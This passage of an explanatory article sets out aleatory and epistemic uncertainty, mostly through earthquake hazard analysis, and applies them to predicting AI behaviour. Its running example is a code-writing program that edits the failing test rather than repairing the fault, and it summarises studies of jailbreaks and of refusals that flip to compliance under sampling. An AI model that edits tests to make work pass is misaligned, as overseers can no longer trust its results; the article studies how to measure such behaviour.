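# Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in predictions of how AI systems will behave

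## The two kinds of uncertainty and what is being predicted about an AI system

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatory and epistemic. Aleatory uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice) is the variation in outcomes that remains when someone repeats a specified trial under a chosen model. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge) is ignorance about which model, or which value of a parameter, is correct. Analysts of earthquakes, volcanoes and nuclear reactors distinguish the two in their calculations. The same division applies to predictions about an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as whether a chatbot will refuse a dangerous request, or whether a program that writes code will repair a fault or instead edit the test that exposed it. These predictions involve aleatory uncertainty because one system can answer the same request in different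 ways, and two systems built to the same plan can turn out different. There is also epistemic uncertainty, since nobody yet knows which theory of learned goals, the goals a system acquires in training, is true.

Two coins show the difference between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The first is known to be fair. The second comes from a box of bent coins, some favouring heads and some tails, and nobody has tossed it. A sensible person would give a probability of one half for heads on the next toss of either coin. If each coin is then tossed ten times and lands heads eight times, the probability stays at one half for the fair coin, but somebody who began by treating every bias of the bent coin as equally likely should now put its probability of heads at (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.75. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* makes the same comparison with a chess match between two strangers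 in place of the bent coin. Enough tosses would pin down the bent coin's bias almost exactly, but the next toss would still be a matter of luck. The bent coin therefore carries both kinds of uncertainty, and tossing it reduces only the epistemic kind.

Earthquake engineers got this vocabulary largely from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), seven specialists whom the US Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute brought together in 1993. SSHAC's *Recommendations for PSHA* (1997) is a guide to probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates how often shaking of each strength will strike a site. It defines epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from the current limits of scientific understanding and that research and better earthquake data could in principle reduce. Aleatory uncertainty is uncertainty that,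 for all practical purposes, nobody can know in detail or reduce. In the committee's thought experiment, if an analyst had thousands of years of earthquake and ground-motion records from the site, the epistemic uncertainty would shrink to almost nothing, but the strongest shaking of the coming year would remain as much a matter of chance as before.

SSHAC conceded that the border between the two kinds of uncertainty is "somewhat arbitrary", since a more elaborate model might make some of what is now treated as chance knowable. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even with a fair coin, anyone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. In the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* (1997), a National Research Council panel that reviewed the committee's work took the objection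 further by comparing two models of earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States. One model scatters random earthquakes evenly over a region, while the other posits particular faults whose number, place and orientation are all uncertain. Geologists know so little about such faults that both models give about the same average hazard, but the second contains far more epistemic uncertainty. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is ultimately epistemic.

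### Naming the trial

Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for ontological errors in probabilistic forecasting models of natural systems*, proposed that before labelling any uncertainty, the analyst should specify an "experimental concept", a description, external to the model, of which observations count as repetitions of one trial. The analyst must judge these observations exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a set of results does not depend on their order. Aleatory variability is then the frequency of the event in that sequence, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of that frequency.

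A volcano makes this concrete. Marzocchi, Selva and Jordan (2021), in *A unified probabilistic framework for volcanic hazard and eruption forecasting*, take a site near a volcano and a threshold load of fallen ash. They write 1 for each year in which the ash exceeds the threshold and 0 for each year in which it does not. If the years are exchangeable, a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti lets the analyst treat them as tosses of one coin of unknown bias. Write q for the unknown frequency and F for the analyst's distribution of belief over it. Then

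P(r exceedances in n years) = ∫ C(n, r) qʳ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʳ dF(q),

where C(n, r) counts the ways of placing r exceedances among n years. The expression after the integral sign is the aleatory part, the spread of possible counts when q is fixed. F is the epistemic part, and it is the only thing in the formula that new data change.

SSHAC had already cited this theorem in defence of its two categories. The National Academies panel replied that the theorem shows how to combine the two uncertainties but not how to tell them apart in practice, as SSHAC itself had admitted. The experimental concept fills that gap because the choice of trial determines which uncertainty is aleatory and which is epistemic, and changing the trial changes the division. For example, the prevailing winds over a volcano differ by season, so an analyst may keep separate records for winters and summers, each with its own frequency.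 The seasonal difference, which the yearly record treated as chance, is then a known difference between two kinds of trial.

Two analysts who choose different trials will still divide the uncertainty differently, so the border is not a natural one, and exchangeability remains a judgement. But each analyst has now written the choice down, so others can dispute it or check the stated frequencies against events. If none of the frequencies the analyst took seriously would plausibly produce the observed record, the check has revealed what Marzocchi and Jordan call an ontological error, an effect that none of the rival models contained. This test is so far mostly an idea in volcanic hazard, where Marzocchi and colleagues knew of no case with a suitable trial, a complete model and enough independent data.

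### Resampling, retraining and changing the recipe

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Given a request, the software uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, called sampling, until the response is complete. A user can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding, but most chatbots use sampling. The easiest trial to repeat is therefore a single response, using the same weights and request but new random draws.

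The weights themselves come out of a training run, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them over a great many examples. Developers usually train in two stages, pretraining on a large body of text and then post-training on examples of the conduct they want. The training recipe is everything they choose: data, architecture, objectives and settings. The seed is the number that fixes what they leave to chance, chiefly the initial weights and the order of the data. Running the same recipe with a new seed gives a new set of weights, and so a second kind of repetition. (The seed does not fix quite everything, since computation on graphics processors is not perfectly repeatable.)

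Researchers have often compared training recipes without repeating the runs with different seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an account of adapting a model to a language with little training data, describes judging one recipe worse than another from a single score for each, without checking that the first would get the same score twice. The team then held the data, settings and number of training steps fixed and varied only the seed, to see how much the score changed between runs. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) had raised the same worry in *The MultiBERTs* about BERT, an early and much-studied language model. They separated conclusions about an "artifact", one trained model, from conclusions about the "procedure" that made it, and released 25 BERT models that differed in initial weights and data order so that others could study the procedure.

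One can also change the recipe. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on models' safeguards, combines all three repetitions in one design. It used 25 pretraining data recipes, three pretraining seeds per recipe and two post-training seeds per pretrained model, which gave 150 models, and drew 20 responses to every request from each model.

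Training recipes are the hardest to treat as repeated trials. Repeated responses from one set of weights to one request are exchangeable almost by construction, and so are training runs that differ only in the seed. But developers choose each new recipe for reasons, often because the last one disappointed them, so it is not a random draw from any population that anyone has described. Uncertainty about what a new recipe will do is therefore mostly epistemic.

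What a single probability means also depends on what is repeated. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, illustrate this with two boys and five biased coins. Tim's two coins land heads with probability 0.4 and 0.3, and Tom's three with probability 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random, the chance of heads is 0.54. If they pick the boy and the coin afresh before every toss, the long-run share of heads will also be 0.54. If one unknown boy keeps tossing one unknown coin, the long-run share will be 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8.

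In this analogy, the coins are training runs and the tosses are responses. A developer who has yet to train a model and wonders how runs of the recipe tend to turn out is in the first situation. A developer who has released one model to millions of users is in the second. The random seed's effect on that model was aleatory before the run, but it is now a fixed fact that the developer may not know.

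### Belief about a frequency

A disposition is how often a system would behave in a given way across a stated range of situations. For the program that writes code, it might be the share of attempts in which the program edits a failing test, over 1,000 equally likely programming tasks. This frequency, q, is undefined until someone names the behaviour, the situations and the system, and "the system" can mean either one set of weights or the training recipe. Sellam and colleagues write L(s) for the average performance, over a stated distribution of test cases, of the model trained with seed s, and θ for the average of L(s) over seeds. If L(s) measures how often the behaviour occurs instead of performance, then L(s) is the disposition of one model and θ is the average disposition of the models the recipe produces.

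Programs that behave differently can have the same average over situations. One program might edit the test in 1% of its attempts at every task, while another might do so every time on ten of the 1,000 tasks and never on the rest. Both have q = 0.01, but repeated attempts at a single task would soon tell them apart. For the second program, a record that mixes the tasks pools two kinds of trial, as the volcano's yearly record pools winters and summers.

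Nobody knows q, so the analyst expresses beliefs about it as a probability distribution over its possible values. The National Academies panel called results in this form "probability of frequency". Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Philosophical aspects of probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA)*, describe the method as using probability theory twice, first for randomness and then for ignorance. Marzocchi and Jordan (2017), in *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Seismic Hazard Analysis*, observe that subjectivists treat all probabilities as epistemic and frequentists treat them all as aleatory, while hazard analysis needs beliefs about frequencies. A strict adherent of either school would therefore allow only one of the two uses.

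SSHAC gives an example of an event whose rate is either 0.01 a year, with probability 0.4, or 0.001 a year, with probability 0.6. The same numbers can be used for q, the chance per attempt that the program edits the test. The chance of seeing no edited test in 100 attempts is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, if q is 0.01, and 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 0.90, if q is 0.001. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 express ignorance about q, while 0.37 and 0.90 express the chance that remains once q is known. Averaging 0.37 and 0.90 with those weights gives an overall probability of about 0.69 of seeing no edited test.

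If none of the 100 attempts contains an edited test, Bayes' theorem lowers the weight on the higher rate from 0.40 to 0.21. After 1,000 clean attempts that weight is below 0.0001, and almost no ignorance about q is left. Outcomes still depend on chance, because at q = 0.001 the next 1,000 attempts have a 63% probability of containing at least one edited test. A seismologist would need millennia of records to reduce ignorance this much, whereas a developer can often run 1,000 attempts in a day. The calculation assumes that one of the two rates is right and that later attempts resemble the tested ones. If the true rate were 0.0001, to which the analyst gave no weight, the analyst could never reach it by updating between 0.01 and 0.001.

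### A model's own uncertainty

Machine-learning papers mostly use "aleatoric" (their usual spelling) and "epistemic" to describe how much confidence a model should have in its own predictions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a language model that must predict the toss of a fair coin. The uncertainty is aleatoric because no further training could improve on 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates epistemic uncertainty with a model trained mainly on English that encounters a language with few written sources, where more multilingual data would help. Both examples concern a model's uncertainty about the world, whereas predicting an AI system's disposition involves people's uncertainty about the model.

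Either kind of uncertainty can be large while the other is small. A model may give the same wrong answer on nearly every draw, so that the aleatory uncertainty is close to zero, while a person who has never run it has no idea what the answer will be. Another model may split evenly between two answers, and someone who has drawn 10,000 responses will know the frequency of each answer to within about one percentage point.

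*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the usual machine-learning formula, H(y | x) = H(y | x, θ) + I(y; θ), where x is the input, y is the prediction and θ is now the model's weights rather than the average over seeds. H is entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread over the possible answers. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread that remains when the weights are fixed. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between prediction and weights, which grows as the predictions from different plausible weights differ more.

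The same disagreement between models can be classed as either kind of uncertainty. Suppose a researcher estimates the second term of the formula by training several copies of a model from different seeds and comparing their answers. Under the formula, disagreement between the copies is epistemic, because it shows that the training data left the question open. For an analyst who treats each run of the training recipe as a trial, the same disagreement is aleatory, because it varies from one trial to the next.

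## How earthquake hazard analysis carries each kind through the calculation

Seismologists handle the two kinds of uncertainty in different steps of one calculation. For each model of the earthquakes near a site, they add up the aleatory uncertainty, meaning everything the model treats as chance, to get the yearly rate at which shaking will exceed any chosen strength. They then repeat this step for every alternative model and compare the rates. The differences between the rates reflect the epistemic uncertainty.

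### The inner and outer steps

A hazard model has two parts. The source model lists the earthquakes that could shake the site and how often they happen. The ground-motion model predicts the shaking from an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. Houng, Ceferino and Abrahamson, in *Fast Propagation of Epistemic Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard via Adaptive Importance Sampling*, give the formula that joins the two parts for a single source of earthquakes. In slightly different notation it is

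λᵢ(a) = νᵢ ∫∫∫ I[uᵢ(m, r, ε) > a] fᵢ(m, r, ε) dm dr dε.

The subscript i identifies the model in use, and λᵢ(a) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds a level a, usually given as a fraction of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The source produces νᵢ earthquakes a year. Each has a magnitude m, a distance r from the site and a scatter term ε, the number of standard deviations by which its shaking lies above or below the median for that magnitude and distance. Together m, r and ε determine the shaking uᵢ, and the joint probability density of m, r and ε is fᵢ. The indicator I equals 1 when the shaking exceeds a and 0 otherwise, so the triple integral is the probability that one earthquake shakes the site harder than a. Multiplying this probability by νᵢ gives λᵢ(a).

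This is the inner integral, and it contains all the aleatory uncertainty. If several earthquake sources could affect a site, the analyst adds their rates. Plotting λᵢ(a) for every value of a gives one hazard curve.

Seismologists measure the scatter on a logarithmic scale because shaking varies by multiplicative factors. If Yᵢ(m, r) is the median shaking and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its natural logarithm, then the shaking ε standard deviations above the median is uᵢ = Yᵢ(m, r) × exp(σᵢε). With σ = 0.6, about two-thirds of earthquakes with the same magnitude and distance produce shaking between 0.55 and 1.8 times the median.

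The outer step deals with the rival models, which disagree partly because analysts have to extrapolate. Lavrentiadis, Abrahamson and colleagues (2021), in *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models*, describe a set of Californian recordings mostly from earthquakes of magnitude 3 to 5, at distances of 20 to 200 km. But many sites in the San Francisco Bay Area lie within 10 km of a fault that can produce an earthquake above magnitude 7.

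Analysts usually set out the alternatives in a logic tree. Each fork is an open question, such as the largest magnitude a fault can produce, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight for how credible the analysts find it. A path from the root to a tip is one complete model, and its weight wᵢ is the product of the weights along the path. The mean hazard is

λ̄(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ λᵢ(a).

To find a fractile at one value of a, the analyst sorts the rates from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order. The 84th fractile is the first rate at which the running total reaches 84%. Because the order of the models can change from one value of a to the next, a fractile curve need not follow any single model.

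### Three models of one fault

Suppose a fault produces earthquakes at a rate of 0.01 a year, all of the same magnitude and at the same distance. The integrals over m and r then disappear, leaving the scatter as the only randomness in the inner integral. With a log scatter of 0.6, the formula reduces to λᵢ(a) = 0.01 × [1 − Φ(ln(a/Yᵢ)/0.6)], where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

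Three ground-motion models give median shaking of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 g at the site, and the analysts weight them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Under the 0.2 g model, a threshold of 0.4 g is (ln 2)/0.6 = 1.16 standard deviations above the median. An earthquake has a 12.4% chance of exceeding that threshold, so shaking exceeds it at a rate of 0.00124 a year. The table gives the yearly rates for this threshold and two others.

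| Threshold | Median 0.1 g (weight 0.3) | Median 0.2 g (weight 0.4) | Median 0.3 g (weight 0.3) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 g | 0.0012 | 0.0050 | 0.0075 | 0.0046 |
| 0.4 g | 0.00010 | 0.0012 | 0.0032 | 0.0015 |
| 0.8 g | 0.0000026 | 0.00010 | 0.00051 | 0.00020 |

At 0.4 g the mean hazard is 0.0015 a year, or about once in 680 years. The 16th, 50th and 84th fractiles are 0.0001, 0.0012 and 0.0032. With only three models, these fractiles are the values on the three curves, whereas a real study may have thousands of curves.

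The models' rates differ more as the shaking gets rarer. The highest rate is 6 times the lowest at 0.2 g, 30 times at 0.4 g and nearly 200 times at 0.8 g. The mean also depends increasingly on the model with the highest rate, which has a weight of 0.3 but accounts for 64% of the mean at 0.4 g and 78% at 0.8 g.

How an analyst divides a continuous range of belief into branches matters a great deal for rare events. Houng and colleagues tested two three-branch schemes on a fault 35 km from a site, where the magnitude, the median shaking and the scatter were all uncertain. Both schemes gave each outer branch a weight of 0.185, but one placed those branches 1.65 standard deviations from the centre and the other placed them 1 standard deviation away. The two mean hazards at 0.5 g differed by a factor of about 1.8, though both schemes represented the same beliefs. Using more branches helps, but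 the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten uncertain quantities with five branches each produce almost 10 million hazard curves, and the logic tree for the US Geological Survey's 2023 Hawaii hazard maps has about 2.9 trillion tips.

Houng and colleagues point out that the mean can be calculated in one step, with a single integral over all the aleatory and epistemic variables. In the example, a computer could repeatedly draw a model at random according to the weights, draw a value of ε, and check whether the shaking exceeds 0.4 g. The share of simulated earthquakes that exceed it would approach 14.7%, which again gives a rate of 0.0015 a year. The analyst needs to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty only to calculate the fractiles.

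### The ergodic assumption

Analysts have traditionally estimated the scatter of 0.6 mainly from how far recordings at many stations, in a small number of well-recorded earthquakes, differed from the predicted shaking. They then used it as the scatter at a single site over many earthquakes. This assumes that shaking is ergodic, meaning that the spread of values across many places is the same as the spread at one place over time. Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, objected to this. A site on soft ground may amplify every earthquake, and the rock between a fault and a site stays much the same from one earthquake to the next. Some of the differences between stations are therefore permanent, and it is a mistake to treat them as random variation that is new in each earthquake.

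Anderson and Brune made the point with an extreme case, in which a fault repeats the same earthquake forever. Before the first earthquake, nobody knows how hard it will shake the site, and the usual scatter describes that ignorance well. Afterward, everyone knows how hard all the later ones will shake it. An analyst who treats the scatter as aleatory would expect the shaking to vary randomly each time, and so would expect the chance of at least one extreme level of shaking to grow over the centuries.

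Over 1,000 years the fault should produce about ten earthquakes. Under the model with a median of 0.2 g, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.4 g is 1 − exp(−1.24), or 71%, if the scatter is aleatory. If the earthquakes are identical, either all of them exceed 0.4 g or none do, and the chance is 12.4%. The average number of exceedances is 1.24 in both cases, and over a single year the two chances are almost the same. Classifying the scatter as aleatory or epistemic therefore does not affect the mean yearly rate, but it does affect the chance of at least one exceedance over a period long enough for several earthquakes. To get that chance right, the analyst must calculate it for each rival model over the whole period before taking the weighted average.

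Anderson and Brune's conference paper *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* gives figures for a more realistic case, in which a magnitude 8 earthquake recurs on a fault 15 km from a site. If all the scatter is aleatory, the shaking level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 earthquake cycles is about 1.6 g. If all of it is epistemic, that level is about 0.87 g and does not change after the first few cycles.

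Their field evidence came from precariously balanced rocks in the Mojave Desert, near the San Andreas fault. Brune estimated that a horizontal acceleration a little above 0.4 g would topple one of them, about 15 km from the fault. Such rocks are around 10,000 years old and must have stood through many large earthquakes, yet hazard maps of the time gave 1.2 to 1.6 g near faults for a return period of about 2,500 years. Anderson and Brune concluded that shaking at each rock had stayed close to the average prediction, so most of the scatter in the regressions reflected fixed differences between places. They also noted that the toppling estimates could be wrong, that magnitude 8 earthquakes could shake the ground less than the regressions predict, or that the remaining rocks could have survived by chance. The rocks are therefore evidence against the maps, but they do not show on their own that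 the ergodic assumption was the cause.

### Moving part of the scatter

The practical remedy is to estimate the permanent differences separately. Lavrentiadis and colleagues set out the simplest version, which in words and slightly changed symbols is

ln(shaking at station s in earthquake e) = prediction + Bₑ + Sₛ + Wₑₛ.

Bₑ is the amount by which earthquake e was stronger or weaker than the prediction at all stations. Sₛ is the amount by which station s amplifies or damps every earthquake. Wₑₛ is what remains. An ergodic model puts all three terms into the scatter. The revised model keeps B and W as aleatory and treats S as a fixed number that the analyst may not know, so S becomes epistemic. Since the terms are independent, their variances add, and the total is the same as before:

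σ²(total) = σ²(aleatory) + σ²(epistemic).

Suppose that the 0.6 in the example consists of 0.48 for B and W together and 0.36 for S (0.48² + 0.36² = 0.6²). Without recordings from the site, the analyst must draw a separate hazard curve for each plausible value of S. Each is steeper than the ergodic calculation's single curve, which had no spread around it, because each has less scatter. For the model with a median of 0.2 g, the mean rate of shaking above 0.4 g is still 0.00124 a year, but the 16th fractile is now 0.00014 and the 84th is 0.0024.

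Recordings from the site then reduce the spread. If they show that the site shakes about 30% less than average (S = −0.36), the rate falls to 0.00014. If they show S = +0.36, the rate rises to 0.0024, about double the ergodic figure. Removing the ergodic assumption can therefore raise or lower the hazard.

Walling and Abrahamson (2012), in *Non-Ergodic Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, estimated how much of the real scatter is permanent. They used recordings of 64 earthquakes at 84 stations in Taiwan, each of which had recorded at least 20 earthquakes, and separated the effects of the site, the path the waves take and the region where the earthquake starts. In their example, the total standard deviation was 0.73, with components of 0.30 for the site, 0.42 for the path, 0.28 for the source region and 0.43 for everything else. About two-thirds of the variance was permanent and in principle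 knowable. *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021) found a somewhat smaller effect, with a total standard deviation 30 to 35% below that of the ergodic models.

Anderson and Brune guessed that the aleatory part would be below 0.15 for large earthquakes. The Taiwanese remainder of 0.43 is about three times that, though no earthquake in that data set exceeded magnitude 6.3. The later data support Anderson and Brune's argument that much of the scatter is permanent, but not their extreme case, in which nearly all of it is.

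Walling and Abrahamson then computed hazard for a hypothetical site between four faults, using 500 random maps of possible path and source effects. Without site data, the mean hazard stayed the same, as in the example above, but the spread between fractiles became much wider. At 0.4 g, the 90th fractile was 1.4 times the 10th in the ergodic calculation, 19.9 times without site data and 6.6 times with some site data. In their summary, they report that epistemic uncertainty increased by up to a factor of four. That does not match these numbers, so the order of the three results is more reliable than their sizes.

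The Californian study calculated hazard for a site in Berkeley in three ways. The ergodic calculation gave a relatively flat mean curve with a narrow band of fractiles. Using regional data alone gave a wide band, and also assuming that past recordings existed at the site gave a narrower one. The mean changed too, because the regional recordings contained some information about Berkeley. At moderate to long return periods, the mean level of shaking differed from the ergodic one by a factor of two to four. Scatter has this much influence because it controls the slope of the hazard curve, as *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) explains, and small changes in slope add up at rare levels of shaking.

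### Counting each term once

When moving the spread of site effects from the scatter to the logic tree, an analyst can forget to remove it from the scatter or forget to add it to the tree. The table shows both errors, again for the model with a median of 0.2 g.

| Treatment of the site term | Scatter within each curve | Spread between curves | Mean rate above 0.4 g | Mean rate above 0.8 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
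| In the scatter only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.00124 | 0.00010 |
| In the tree only | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00124 | 0.00010 |
| In both | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.0016 | 0.00024 |
| In neither | 0.48 | 0 | 0.00074 | 0.00002 |

Counting the site term twice raises the mean hazard by 30% at 0.4 g and more than doubles it at 0.8 g. Leaving it out is the worse error at 0.8 g, where it makes the result too low by a factor of about five. An analyst with good recordings may use the smaller scatter with no spread, but only together with the measured value of S.

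These errors are easy to make when there are many terms. *Framework for Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for the Ground‐Motion Characterization* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) proposes a checklist of six terms, each of which must enter the calculation "once and only once". It divides a ground-motion model into its method, the basic formulation for computing shaking, and its parameters, the inputs that the hazard integral does not already cover. For each, the analyst has to state the aleatory variability, the epistemic uncertainty in the median, and the epistemic uncertainty in the size of the aleatory variability. The last of these is easy to forget. Two analysts may agree on the median shaking but disagree about whether the scatter is 0.5 or 0.6, and at 0.8 g the rate would be almost four times as high with the larger figure.

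Seismologists are now applying the checklist to computer simulations of earthquakes. *Initial Calculations of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Physics-based PSHA* (2026), a conference abstract, starts from the total misfit between simulated and recorded shaking in California. It estimates the epistemic part by varying the assumed speed of seismic waves in the rock and how the fault ruptures.

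### How the label depends on the model

What counts as aleatory depends on how much the model is meant to explain. This choice affects the fractiles in the National Academies panel's two models, one with random earthquakes and the other with uncertain faults. Suppose that earthquakes occur in a region at a rate of 0.01 a year, and that one starting near the site has a 30% chance of causing shaking above 0.4 g there, while one far away has a 2% chance. In the random-source model, every earthquake has a 10% chance of being near. The rate of exceedance is 0.01 × (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.00048 a year, and there is one hazard curve.

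Under the fault model, all the earthquakes come from one fault, and geologists give a 10% probability that it is the near one. There are now two curves, one with a rate of 0.003 and a weight of 0.1, and the other with a rate of 0.0002 and a weight of 0.9. The mean is still 0.00048, but the median has fallen by more than half, to 0.0002, only because the analyst chose a more detailed model. Nobody has learned anything new about the region. The panel concluded that any decision based on a fractile, including the median, depends on an essentially arbitrary choice. This does not settle whether people should act on the mean instead.

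Liou and Abrahamson accept that the labels depend on the model but deny that this makes them arbitrary. In their account, aleatory variability comes mainly from physical behaviour that the model leaves out, while epistemic uncertainty is doubt about whether the effects it includes are correct. A simple model leaves out more, so it has a larger aleatory part, while a complex model includes more effects that might be wrong. They argued in an earlier conference abstract, *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* (2023), that no ambiguity remains once the analyst has chosen a level of simplification.

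Anderson and Brune proposed an absolute standard, under which only things that change from one earthquake to the next at the same fault and site are aleatory, and the effects of the path and the site are always epistemic. This amounts to fixing the trial, as Marzocchi and Jordan later recommended, with each repeat of the earthquake as one trial. The standard settles how to classify S, but the label for the fault's effects still depends on the model, because a better account of how faults rupture might predict some of the changes between earthquakes.

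Engineers sometimes label uncertainty as aleatory out of habit, without good reason. Barani and Spallarossa (2016), in *Partitioning of epistemic uncertainty and aleatory variability in site specific PSHA*, observe that engineers commonly handle unknown soil by generating many random soil columns and including the resulting spread in the aleatory variability. But the site has only one soil column, so the spread reflects the engineers' ignorance of what is in it. Barani and Spallarossa instead use the same simulations to compute a separate amplification function, and from it a separate hazard curve, for each random column. A borehole could then narrow the range of curves.

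### How wide the spread is in real studies

If the split depends on so many choices, we might expect studies of different sites to report very different amounts of epistemic uncertainty. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, checked this for thirty site studies, all but one for nuclear facilities. For a fixed rate, such as once in 10,000 years, they read the level of shaking from each fractile curve. They then fitted a lognormal distribution to those levels and used its standard deviation in log units to measure the spread.

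Most values fell between 0.3 and 0.6. This means that the shaking on the 84th fractile curve was between 1.8 and 3.3 times the shaking on the 16th. The three-model example is near the top of this range, because its outer curves are a factor of three apart in shaking, which corresponds to 0.55. (Measured in rates at a fixed level of shaking, the same curves are 30 times apart at 0.4 g, so it matters which way one reads the graph.)

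A few studies were outliers. One, of the Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia, had a spread of about 0.1 for peak acceleration. Another, of the Vogtle plant in the United States, had a spread of about 1.2 for two other measures of shaking, or a factor of 11 between the 16th and 84th fractiles. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out the Vogtle study, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1994. Livermore and the Electric Power Research Institute had both studied nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States at about that time. Their median curves were broadly similar, but Livermore's fractiles were so much wider that its mean hazard was significantly higher. This disagreement led to the creation of SSHAC.

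SSHAC's procedures seem to have affected uncertainty less than one might expect. Fourteen of the thirty studies followed them, at levels ranging from a small team (Level 1) to a large, structured exercise in which many experts interact (Level 4). Aldama-Bustos and Douglas found no clear pattern across the levels, although the Level 3 studies agreed with one another somewhat better than the studies that did not follow SSHAC. They suggest that practice may have become similar across all the studies because nuclear regulation is strict and because SSHAC's ideas influenced studies that did not formally adopt them. Spread was generally larger in geologically stable regions, where earthquakes are rare and records are few. It stayed roughly constant for shaking with return periods from 475 to 100,000 years, which surprised them, since rarer events should be harder to predict.

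Successive studies of one site usually showed less uncertainty, as one would hope if data had accumulated in between. Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed store for American nuclear waste, was an exception. For slow, one-second shaking at a return period of 10,000 years, the spread rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary 1996 study to about 0.5 in a Level 4 study five years later. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas think this was probably because the later experts described their uncertainty more thoroughly. The spread therefore measures the uncertainty that analysts included in their logic trees, which can be less than they should have included. A narrow spread may come from good data, as it plausibly did at Krško, where the earthquake catalogue was relatively large, or from a tree that omits plausible alternatives.

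## Variation between responses of one trained model

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary because it draws tokens at random, even though its weights stay fixed. One unlikely token near the start can change the whole response, because the probability of each later token depends on all the text so far. For example, the model will probably refuse a request if its reply opens with an apology, and help if it opens with "Sure".

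### Temperature

A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random the draws are. The weights give each possible next token a score, zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities by

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a reply to a dangerous request can start with only one of two tokens. One has a score of 2 and leads to a refusal, and the other has a score of 0 and leads to compliance. At a temperature of T = 1, the model complies 11.9% of the time. At T = 2 it complies 26.9% of the time, and at T = 0.5 only 1.8%. The chance of compliance approaches zero as T does, and software implements a temperature of exactly zero as greedy decoding.

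Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often a model's refusal of a harmful request depends on random sampling. He sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, at four temperatures and with five seeds each. The seeds fix the random choices made in sampling a response, not those made in training. Another language model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 responses to a request received more than one label for between 18% and 28% of requests. Some of that variation comes from mixing temperatures. When only the seed varied, the label changed for 7.8% of requests at temperature zero and 19.4% at temperature one, averaged over the models.

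Greedy decoding should give the same text with every seed, but Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text with all five seeds for only 73.4% of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%, probably because of rounding on the graphics processors. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels for nine of the 154 requests where Qwen's five texts were identical. When Larsen kept only the responses on which two judges agreed, the share of requests with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5% for the two models that both judges had labelled. The headline figures therefore overstate how often the models' own decisions change, though by an unknown amount, because filtering also removes responses that were truly borderline.

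The flips were concentrated in a few kinds of request. For Llama, 89% of the requests about copyrighted text had fewer than 16 of 20 responses with the same label, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Each request has its own compliance rate, and most of these rates are close to zero.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness within a prompt but leaves the differences between prompts, and can enlarge them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At T = 1, the score on one answer to a random question has a variance of 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from sampling and 1/12 from differences between questions. At T = 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The sampling variance disappears,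 but the variance between questions triples to 1/4, and asking each question again no longer reduces the variance.

Temperature can also change the average. If the chances run from 1/3 to 1 instead, the expected score is 2/3 at T = 1 and 3/4 at T = 0. If the two-token model above had those same two scores for every dangerous request, a developer who tested at T = 0 would see no compliance, while users at T = 1 would get it about once in eight tries. The temperature is therefore part of the trial's definition, and a disposition measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

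### Estimating a rate

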